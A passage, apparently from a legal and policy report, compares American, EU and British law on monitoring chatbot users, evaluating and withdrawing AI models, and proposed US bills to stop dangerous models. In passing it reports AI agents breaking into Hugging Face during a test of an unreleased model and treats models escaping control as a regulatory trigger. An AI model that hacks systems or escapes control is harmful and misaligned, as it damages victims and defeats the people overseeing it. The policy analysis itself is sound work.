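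These studies cannot show why any one person stopped reading, and public interest in terrorism may have been fading anyway, though Penney's comparison with other groups of Wikipedia articles makes that explanation less likely. The studies concern secret mass surveillance by a spy agency, so they are of little use in judging a published rule on companies that rent hundreds of chips. They are more relevant to a rule requiring chatbot providers to report users' questions. People tell chatbots more than they tell a search engine, so the effect could be larger, but the studies do not measure it.

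Even good evidence of self-censorship may not be enough for a court to hear a user's case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists challenged the army's surveillance of civilian protests. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the activists complained only that the surveillance discouraged them from speaking, and had not shown that it had harmed them or was about to. A user faces the same obstacle if she merely fears that officials will read her prompts, but not if a provider has refused her or police have obtained her chats.

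### Watching patterns instead of people

Companies can learn a good deal about misuse without having staff read everyone's chats. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study how people use its models. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model then labels each group without personal details. The tool discards groups with too few people. For the remaining groups, staff see a label, such as "help with debugging websites", and a rough count.

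This method is good at finding coordinated misuse. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam with similar prompts, although no single conversation looked suspicious. A regulator could also use it to learn that questions about breaking into hospital software had doubled in a month. But someone must trace a group of conversations back to its accounts before the company can close them, and the analysis is then no longer anonymous.

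The method is bad at finding one careful person. It protects privacy by discarding small groups, so if only one user in the country were designing a new pathogen, it would discard that user's chats too. It would also miss someone who splits a project among several companies' models or runs an open-weight model on their own computer, but reading everyone's chats at one company would not catch those people either.

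To find the few dangerous users, companies run automated classifiers on every conversation and let staff read only the flagged ones. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99 of them and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand would still flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged conversation in a thousand would be dangerous. A second automated check can reduce the number that people read, but sending every flagged conversation to the police would expose a very large number of innocent users.

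Congress requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they find but does not require them to search for it, which has helped courts treat the companies' searches as private. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every prompt for signs of a crime, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the state, as a developer might argue about compulsory audits.

Privacy is easier to protect when monitoring large training runs. Without opening a customer's files, a cloud provider can count chips and hours, and it can often distinguish training from ordinary use by how much data the chips exchange. These measurements show that someone is training something large, but not whether it is a hacking model or a weather model. The provider could report only the runs above a threshold, and officials could then ask those customers what they were building. A developer could still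 hide a run by splitting it among providers.

Identity checks can also be less intrusive. A university or professional body could confirm that someone is a qualified security researcher and give her a digital credential, which she could use to prove to the AI company that she is approved without revealing her name. The company could still ban the credential if she misused the model. The issuer would know who she was, so police with a warrant could find her, but the AI company would have no record linking her name to her prompts.

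## How do European and British rights law treat the same measures?

European courts judge most limits on rights by a single test, proportionality, instead of first choosing among levels of scrutiny. In the European Union, the test comes from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Britain dropped the Charter when it left the EU, but its courts still apply the European Convention on Human Rights, an older treaty with its own court in Strasbourg.

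The United States has no statute like the EU's AI Act, which expressly lets officials demand documents about a model, test it and order it off the market. A developer in the EU therefore has less room to argue that officials lacked any authority to act.

### Proportionality, step by step

Article 52 of the Charter sets the conditions for limiting a right, and a case about television shows how judges apply them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned broadcasts by RT France, a channel funded by the Russian state. The General Court, which hears most companies' challenges to EU decisions, upheld the ban in *RT France v Council* (2022). The analysis has six steps:

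1. A law must provide for the limit clearly enough for people to foresee it. The EU had imposed the ban in a published regulation.
2. The limit must leave the essence of the right intact. The ban was temporary, and RT France could still do research and interviews.
3. The limit must serve the general interest or protect other people's rights. The EU wanted to protect public order and security from wartime propaganda.
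4. The limit must help to achieve that aim, as taking the channel off the air did.
5. No milder measure may work as well. The court did not think a warning banner would have been enough.
6. The harm must not outweigh the benefit. The court gave more weight to the EU's aims than to the channel's losses.

European judges apply these steps more or less strictly depending on the right and how seriously the measure affects it. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down a law that made telecoms companies keep records of nearly everyone's calls and messages for at least six months. It was much more lenient in *Sky Österreich* (2013), where a broadcaster with exclusive football rights had to let rivals show short extracts almost for free. The judges said public authorities may interfere with business freedom in many ways.

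A European developer can challenge an order against its product without proving that its model is speech, because the order limits its business freedom. If the developer also persuades the court that the order restricts expression, the court reviews it more strictly. But lawmakers find it harder to predict the outcome, since so much depends on how judges weigh the facts.

### The rights at stake

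Article 7 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Both cover users whose chats an evaluator might read. EU law has no equivalent of the American third-party doctrine, so users keep these rights when a company stores their conversations.

Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, including the freedom to receive information "without interference by public authority". A user who loses access to a model can rely on those words, whereas an American user has to argue from court decisions. Whether a machine's answer counts as such information remains open.

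Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, and an order to withdraw a model from the market limits that freedom. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court, and Article 41 gives people the right to respond before EU officials take a decision that would harm them.

### Four powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that these rules apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's revoked order.

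The European Commission, the EU's executive, has enforced these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 set out its four main powers.

| Power | Trigger | Procedural protection | Route to court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents (91) | The Commission needs them to check compliance, or its scientific panel justifies a request | Written purpose, legal basis and deadline, with a warning about fines | Action to annul a binding request |
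| Evaluate a model (92) | The documents were insufficient, or officials are investigating a systemic risk | Consultation of the member states' AI Board; written reasons and deadline | Action to annul the decision requiring access |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A hearing, which may come afterwards in an emergency | Action to annul, with a request to suspend the order |
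| Fine a provider (101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to cooperate | Preliminary findings, access to the file and time to reply | The court may cancel, reduce or increase the fine |

The EU's courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the AI Act, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company normally has about two months to challenge a decision in the General Court. The decision stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it, so a developer could lose its market before the court rules in its favour.

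A request for documents is the mildest of these powers, but a provider must answer it. Competition law suggests one limit. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a company must provide facts and documents but need not admit that it broke the law. A laboratory would therefore have to produce its test results, but it could probably refuse to answer a question if the answer would be an admission that it broke the law.

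Evaluations can involve much deeper access. Article 92 mentions APIs and source code, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds model weights, hosting infrastructure and every level of access the provider's own employees have. Officials can also make the provider switch off logs of the officials' activity to keep their tests secret. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. Outside experts must be independent of the provider and protect its secrets, and the provider may object to experts who don't meet these requirements. But no judge has to approve the access beforehand, and a provider that refuses it risks a fine.

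The conditions for withdrawing a model are the vaguest. The Commission can order safety improvements over a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The separate clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition, although these measures are harsher. A court would have to set the missing limits by applying proportionality, above all by asking why safety improvements were not enough.

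Article 94, as adopted in 2024, takes its hearing rule from EU product law. Officials must give a company at least 10 working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. The Commission may also negotiate with the provider before acting and make the provider's promises binding. Anthropic's commitments in June 2026 served a similar purpose.

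In an emergency the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if it finds at first sight that the provider has broken the Act. The implementing regulation sets no time limit on such an order. The regulation may also be open to legal challenge, because none of the four articles mentions interim measures. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), a case about patrols at sea borders, the Court of Justice held that the legislature itself must decide on powers that seriously affect fundamental rights. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict models and that its regulation only settles the procedure.

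Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The draft rules allowed only 14 days, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

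The European rules on access to the file offer a way to handle secret evidence. The company sees the documents behind the findings with confidential parts removed, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full versions if they promise not to share them. In June 2026, a similar arrangement would have let an independent engineer check the Amazon report for Anthropic without making the bypass public. But the European rules exclude the Commission's internal documents and apply only when the company faces a fine.

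### When open-source models lose their exemption

The Act exempts some open-source developers from writing technical documentation for the AI Office or for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

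A developer loses the exemption if its model counts as a systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, it also loses the exemption if its licence bans commercial use or if it charges for access. "Open-weight" is therefore a wider category than "open-source" in the Act's sense.

The exemption protects small projects and university groups, whose models are unlikely to be very dangerous, and does not cover the strongest open-weight models. That is sensible, but a threshold based on training effort is crude. A small model trained specifically for hacking could fall below it, and the Commission would then have to designate that model individually.

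### The first requests

The Commission began to use its powers within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

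Mondaq dates the AI Office's requests for information to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because Mätzler represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen announced the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

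Mätzler also reports that the AI Office used the title "Simple request for information". The title could confuse a company's lawyers, because elsewhere in the Act a company may ignore a "simple request", whereas Article 91 requires an answer. The difference also affects whether the company can challenge the request in court, so the AI Office should say which kind of request it is making.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in answer to a question about OpenAI's agents that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October it was still reviewing the companies' replies, and it appears not to have imposed a fine or ordered a withdrawal. European courts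 have therefore had little chance to rule on how far these powers go.

### Inspectors at the door

European law protects business premises, though less strongly than homes. In 1985 French competition inspectors searched 56 companies at once and took several thousand documents, without a warrant. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for three road-building companies that had complained. It held that the right to respect for one's home can extend to a company's offices, and that French law had let inspectors decide how many searches to make and how far to take them.

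An inspection does not always require a warrant. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), a bakery won because no judge had approved the inspection beforehand and none could review it properly afterwards. The following year, in *Deutsche Bahn v Commission*, the Court of Justice accepted that full review afterwards can make up for the lack of a warrant. It still annulled two of the Commission's three inspection decisions because officials had told their inspectors about a separate suspicion before the first visit, and the inspectors had then found documents about it.

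These cases now matter for AI because a July 2026 amendment, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, lets AI Office officials enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. These powers cover AI systems, such as chatbots, when the same company makes both the system and the model behind it. They also cover AI in very large online platforms. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared the inspection powers in a draft to those in competition law.

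Where national law requires a judge to approve a search, the AI Office must apply for that approval. But the judge may check only that the search is not arbitrary or excessive. The judge may not question whether it is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file, and only the EU's courts can rule on whether the decision to search was lawful. An American judge asked for an inspection warrant has more freedom to refuse.

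The power applies only within the EU, so officials could search an office in Dublin but not a headquarters in San Francisco. For most leading American models, a demand for remote access to the weights will therefore matter more than a search.

### Human rights as a reason to regulate

British courts apply a proportionality test much like the EU's. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the Treasury had shut an Iranian bank out of London's financial markets to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court ruled for the bank because the Treasury had singled it out without good reason and given it no chance to respond beforehand. A developer in Anthropic's position could raise both objections. But British judges can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with the Convention, not strike it down, and Parliament decides how to respond.

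Britain has no law like the AI Act. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both houses, called for one. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee complains that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop a dangerous one. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute only if they choose to.

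The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants prior approval for high-risk systems and a single regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, add that the regulator could test systems before release and withdraw risky ones. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee would prohibit certain activities, including the development of very powerful AI such as superintelligence, and leave the details to a public consultation.

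The committee treats human rights as a reason for these controls. That argument is easier to make under the Convention than under the US Constitution, because the Convention sometimes obliges a state to protect people from harm that others cause. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the Strasbourg court held that Switzerland had breached such a duty by doing too little about climate change. The US Supreme Court held in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989) that the Constitution generally does not require the state to protect people from private violence.

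Much of the committee's evidence concerns discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge automated decisions. It supports rules for employers that screen job applicants with AI more than it supports a power to block new models. The hacking incidents are better evidence for that power, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* notes that the report cites OpenAI's July incident. Britain's data-protection regulator was also less worried about current law, and told the committee that the law could handle AI's challenges to privacy, which were not "insurmountable".

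The government's reply was due by 14 November. Privacy International, which campaigns for such a law, says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

### Withdrawing an open-weight model

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. A month later, testers find that it can break into hospital networks without human help. People have already downloaded 200,000 copies. Officials in Brussels and Washington each order the company to withdraw the model.

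Under the EU's AI Act, the model is above the threshold, so the company has lost the open-source exemption, and Article 93 gives officials a legal basis to act. To issue an immediate interim order, they would also have to point to a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess the hacking risk, because a dangerous model does not by itself prove that the company broke the law.

Protecting hospitals is clearly a legitimate aim, but the company would say the order cannot achieve it with so many copies in circulation. The Commission could reply that a measure need only help achieve its aim, and that removing the official download would slow the spread. That reply would be stronger on the second day than after a month. It would also be weaker if the Commission left an equally capable rival model online, since EU courts expect a restriction to pursue its aim consistently.

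On necessity, the company might offer to add safeguards or release the model only to approved researchers. Safeguards would achieve little, because users can remove them from open weights. Restricted access is a more serious alternative, so the Commission would have to explain why it was not enough. The court would then weigh the remaining benefit against the loss to researchers and businesses. The Commission would probably win if it had good test results and a prompt order.

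In the United States, the government might lose for lack of authority, because no federal statute lets officials recall a model and the export rules exempt published software. If Congress passed a recall statute and a judge applied intermediate scrutiny, the government, unlike the Commission, would not have to choose the least restrictive measure. But an order against any further publication could also face the presumption against prior restraint, which has no counterpart in the Commission's case.

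Neither order would retrieve the 200,000 copies. Article 93 applies to the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it against a student in Lyon who had already downloaded the file.

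## How have lawmakers and advocates weighed these rights against the danger?

American officials had three chances in 2024 and 2025 to restrict the most capable models, and each time they either exempted open weights or dropped the restriction, even though no court had ruled that weights are speech. In 2026 members of both parties proposed bills that would let the government stop a model, and the debate shifted to how much evidence the government should need and who should judge that evidence.

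### Three early decisions

In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked the public how the government should treat open-weight models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a digital-rights group, replied that open models would probably bring a wide range of benefits, by analogy with open-source software. It wanted the government to help developers work out good practice, and warned that the First Amendment might limit stronger measures. The analogy only partly works. Researchers can run, study and retrain an open-weight model, but nobody can find and fix a dangerous line in a weights file as they could in source code.

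*Public Interest Comment* (2024), from the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours new technology, argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. It also called the distinction between open and closed models somewhat arbitrary. That is hard to accept for regulatory purposes, because a company can withdraw a closed model after release but not an open one.

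In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the danger grew.

Two months later Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Meta, which published its models' weights, had opposed the bill. Newsom objected that it would give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether people were using a model in risky settings, but he did not base his veto on free speech.

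The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required export licences for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because a licence protects little when people abroad can download something better. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

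*The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares this approach to guarding a factory while its blueprints are online. It expresses doubt that anyone has a workable alternative, partly because of what it calls longstanding First Amendment protection for code. That protection is less settled than the essay suggests, since the Third Circuit refused in February 2026 to presume that code is speech. Even so, *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that the Supreme Court has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

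### What does one model add to the danger?

AI companies resumed arguing over open weights in July 2026. Much of their disagreement is about facts that a court would also need. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction would reduce the danger, which is hard if attackers already have what they need.

NTIA's report assessed marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. Suppose an attack takes ten difficult steps. A criminal can manage three of them with textbooks and a search engine, six with the best open-weight model, and seven with a new model. Someone who opposes a restriction will compare the new model with the open-weight one and say it adds one step, while someone who supports the restriction will compare it with textbooks and search and say it adds four.

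If the government compares each model only with its predecessor, it could allow four releases that each add one step of an attack, and a criminal could then complete the attack although no single release looked dangerous. Comparing each model only with textbooks could lead the government to block a model that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get from earlier models.

When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it compared the model with weaker AI models, not with textbooks. The main U.S. House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would write a baseline for such comparisons into law, though not a very clear one. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill in July. It would let the commerce secretary stop a model that poses a catastrophic risk. Its definition of that risk leaves out information that people can already get, in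 much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The bill therefore counts textbooks, but not rival chatbots, as something attackers already have.

The same definition counts help with building a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model's help is already publicly available because people can download a rival model that offers the same help. If the developer is right, every strong open-weight release would weaken the government's case against the next model. Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating whether help from other AI models counts as publicly available.

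### Can anyone take a published model back?

The two sides mostly agree about the facts on this question. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one candidate because running a very large model for thousands of users takes a lot of chips, though restricting it is a poor way to stop one attacker with a smaller model.

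Supporters of restrictions conclude that officials must review a model before publication because they won't get another chance. Opponents conclude that the government would have to restrain publication based on a forecast, which the presumption against prior restraint is meant to discourage.

An order under the FRONTIER Act could do little once a model's weights have been released. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. Unless the secretary decided otherwise, it would also cover altered versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. But it would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights and works alone, because he is not acting in concert with anyone.

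A developer could reduce the disagreement by releasing in stages. It could offer the model through an API for a few months, watch for misuse, and publish the weights if nothing serious happened. Officials would then have evidence from real use instead of a forecast, and the developer would lose time but keep the right to publish. This would work less well for a university group that can't afford to run an API, and for dangers that appear only after someone removes the safeguards.

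### How long before others catch up?

Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that is right, anyone will be able to download a model between May and August with a cyber ability that a laboratory first sold through an API in January.

People who favour restrictions see those months as time for defenders to repair their software. That only works if the defenders have access to the strongest model, so this argument supports a limited launch better than a complete shutdown like the one in June.

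People who oppose restrictions point out that the delay is short. If a government blocks one American company's model for half a year, a foreign laboratory may have published an equivalent by then. A FRONTIER Act order could last 135 days without renewal, 45 provisionally and 90 after a final decision. That is about four and a half months, slightly more than the low end of the British estimate.

Both sides want to draw more from the estimate than it can support. It covers cyber tasks, so it can't be used to judge the risk from biological weapons. Success on a test is also different from success against a defended network, and a gap measured one summer may widen or shrink by the next. The estimate supports a short delay that defenders can use to prepare, and counts against an indefinite ban on a single model.

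### Three proposals to stop a model

Three proposals would give the government direct power to stop a model, which it lacked in June. Only one, the FRONTIER Act, has a published text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays Politico's account of a draft Anthropic has shown to members of Congress.

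| | House FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage | The government judges one of the most advanced models unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
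| Who decides | The commerce secretary | The government; its exact powers were still under discussion in September | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Standard of proof | "Adequate evidence", if the developer asks for a hearing | No published text | The draft is private |
| Deadline | A provisional order lapses within 45 days, and a final one after 90 unless renewed | No published text | The draft is private |
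| Court review | After the final order, except for some constitutional claims | The company may go to federal court | A judge rules before the model has to stop |

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 1 March. He must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but he can skip this if he explains in writing why the danger is too close to wait. If the developer asks for a hearing the next day, the secretary has until 1 April to decide, and he can appoint the hearing officer himself. If he rules against the developer, he has seven days to issue a final order, which lapses in early July unless he makes a new finding. The developer can sue once he issues the final order, and the court must set a schedule within ten days.

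At the hearing, the secretary must hand over all the information he relied on. That would have helped Anthropic in June, but he may take 30 days to decide, which is longer than that shutdown lasted.

The bill requires only "adequate evidence", which is a low standard of proof. Its definitions do not explain the phrase, but federal contracting rules use it for suspending a contractor, and there it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That standard is sensible for the first days of an emergency but weak for a final order that the secretary can renew every 90 days, particularly since the reviewing judge decides only whether the order was arbitrary or unlawful, not whether the secretary was right.

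The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists penalties of up to $10 million a day for violating an order, and criminal liability for wilful violations. Few developers would ignore an order in the hope that a court would later strike it down.

Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a court before a model could be suspended, and no other federal agency could suspend one. The company has an interest in this rule after its disputes with Commerce and the Pentagon. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) states that no known incident at a leading laboratory has caused deaths or damage on the scale the draft sets as its trigger. Charlie Bullock, of the think tank Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Reuters.

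The House bill is also meant to prevent a repeat of June. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could get around that by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter referred to foreign military intelligence services, which a future secretary could argue are an export concern rather than a catastrophic risk.

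### Would the proposals protect speech?

Vagle's advice to build First Amendment protections into any licensing of model weights is prudent, because a law with those protections would survive whether or not courts treat weights as speech. If the licensing scheme is content-based, *Freedman* requires the government to act by a short deadline and prove its case in court, and requires the court to issue a final ruling promptly.

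Under all three proposals, a developer could release its model unless the government acted, so none is a licence in the ordinary sense. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, by contrast, would make nearly every covered release wait for a review. This difference makes the three proposals easier to defend against a free-speech challenge, but an order issued before release would still be a prior restraint if the model counted as speech.

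The FRONTIER Act meets the requirement of a fixed deadline but not the other two, because the developer has to sue and no court may hear an ordinary challenge until there is a final order. Courts may still hear claims that the section itself, or the secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. A developer that accused the secretary of using a particular order to punish it for criticism would have to stretch that wording to cover its case.

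A court would probably not require the missing safeguards for an order against a model that breaks into networks. But it could strike down an order against a model that explains how to make a nerve agent for lacking them, because that order would restrict speech based on its content. Congress could fix the bill by requiring the secretary to file a case within two weeks of a provisional order and prove the danger in court.

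The trigger is also less precise than it looks. Its thresholds of fifty people and $1 billion describe a disaster that has not happened, and experts may disagree completely about how likely it is. Before making a final finding, the secretary must apply any methods he has published for judging the risk. Requiring him to publish such methods would give developers better warning than the figures do.

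Anthropic's draft comes closest to *Freedman*, because the government would have to start the case. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order within hours, which weakens the usual objection that courts are too slow for an emergency. They can do so without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm, and the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. If the final statute kept that power, officials would lose little speed, and a judge would have read their evidence on the first day. Under the Senate draft, as Stan describes it, the company would have to bring the challenge, an arrangement the Supreme Court rejected for Maryland's film censors in *Freedman*.

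### Critics who want more power

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the FRONTIER Act, complains that the government would see a lot but "only act on large events". Developers would have to report a theft of weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, but the government could stop a model only if the danger were much larger.

The criticism is partly right. The harm must come from a single incident, so a model that helped criminals with a thousand separate attacks costing $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the test, unless one attack also threatened harm on the required scale. But the secretary could act before a disaster. The bill calls a risk imminent if it is "present or impending", which read literally means that the risk must exist now, not that the deaths must be close. The attack on Hugging Face did not cost $1 billion, but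 officials could use it as evidence that the same agents might do far more damage to a hospital network or a power company. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly, because the literal reading would let the government stop almost any model with serious hacking skills.

Another gap is in who would have to report a danger. Licensed private evaluators would have to refer an imminent danger to the secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need to hire one. A smaller company could train a frontier model and publish its weights without such an evaluator ever seeing it. The secretary could still act on his own, but perhaps only after people had copied the weights. Advocates of stronger rules also wanted changes, as in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*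 (2026) by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead let the Homeland Security Department order a company to slow or shut down an AI system after an incident. Their AI Kill Switch Act would also require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company has not offered to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so the bill might not have covered the event its sponsors were responding to.

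The bill would probably miss most open-weight models too. It covers a system offered to others only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Developers earn far less than that from models they give away, and they could not switch off copies that others have downloaded.

Some campaigners think a power to stop individual models is not enough. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Irreplaceable, one of the groups suing five laboratories in San Francisco, has started a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. Officials would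 also not have to judge each model, but a pause would stop harmless research too, so it would be much harder to defend under any test of whether a narrower rule would be enough.

### Critics who want no such power

At the other extreme, *LLMs and SCOTUS*, the blog post that rejects almost all AI regulation, relies on the Supreme Court's rule that the state can punish calls for lawbreaking only if they are likely to produce "imminent lawless action". It argues that even people who fear AI can't say today's models pose such a danger.

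That rule concerns speakers who urge others to break the law, so it fits a chatbot that writes a fiery pamphlet but not an agent that breaks into a server itself. The July attack also weakens the claim that the danger is remote.

A more practical objection is that the law should punish harmful uses instead of regulating models. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes both sides. Supporters of rules on use say developers stay free to experiment without licences and technical standards. Supporters of rules on models reply that their approach puts the burden on a few developers and leaves everyone else free to use the technology as they like. The Carnegie essay warns that rules on use can be as burdensome as rules on models, often more so, citing the EU's AI Act and similar state bills.

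Rules on use also limit liberty in a way their supporters tend to overlook. Enforcing them requires finding out what people do with their models, usually by reading prompts or checking identities. Testing a model before release doesn't expose any user's conversations. The threat of punishment also does little to deter attackers in countries that won't extradite them. The case for relying on punishment is strongest where the harm is limited and courts can compensate the victims, as with fraud or a discriminatory hiring tool.

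### After the November elections

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass the bill by 3 January 2027, it expires and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

They will then face a different Congress. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Thune and Cruz will lose the majority that let them set the Senate's timetable. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

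The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Its sponsors aimed it at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. An outline that Trahan released on 19 November would instead override weaker state laws and keep stronger ones, Broadband Breakfast reports. A developer that objects to publishing its risk assessments would then have to challenge the remaining state laws in court. Trahan had not published the text of a bill by 26 November.

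According to AP, there was still no clear consensus in early December on which ideas should go into a final law or whether federal rules should override state ones. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says bipartisan interest creates openings for legislation but predicts that divided government will make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Even with every Democrat's vote, a bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House.
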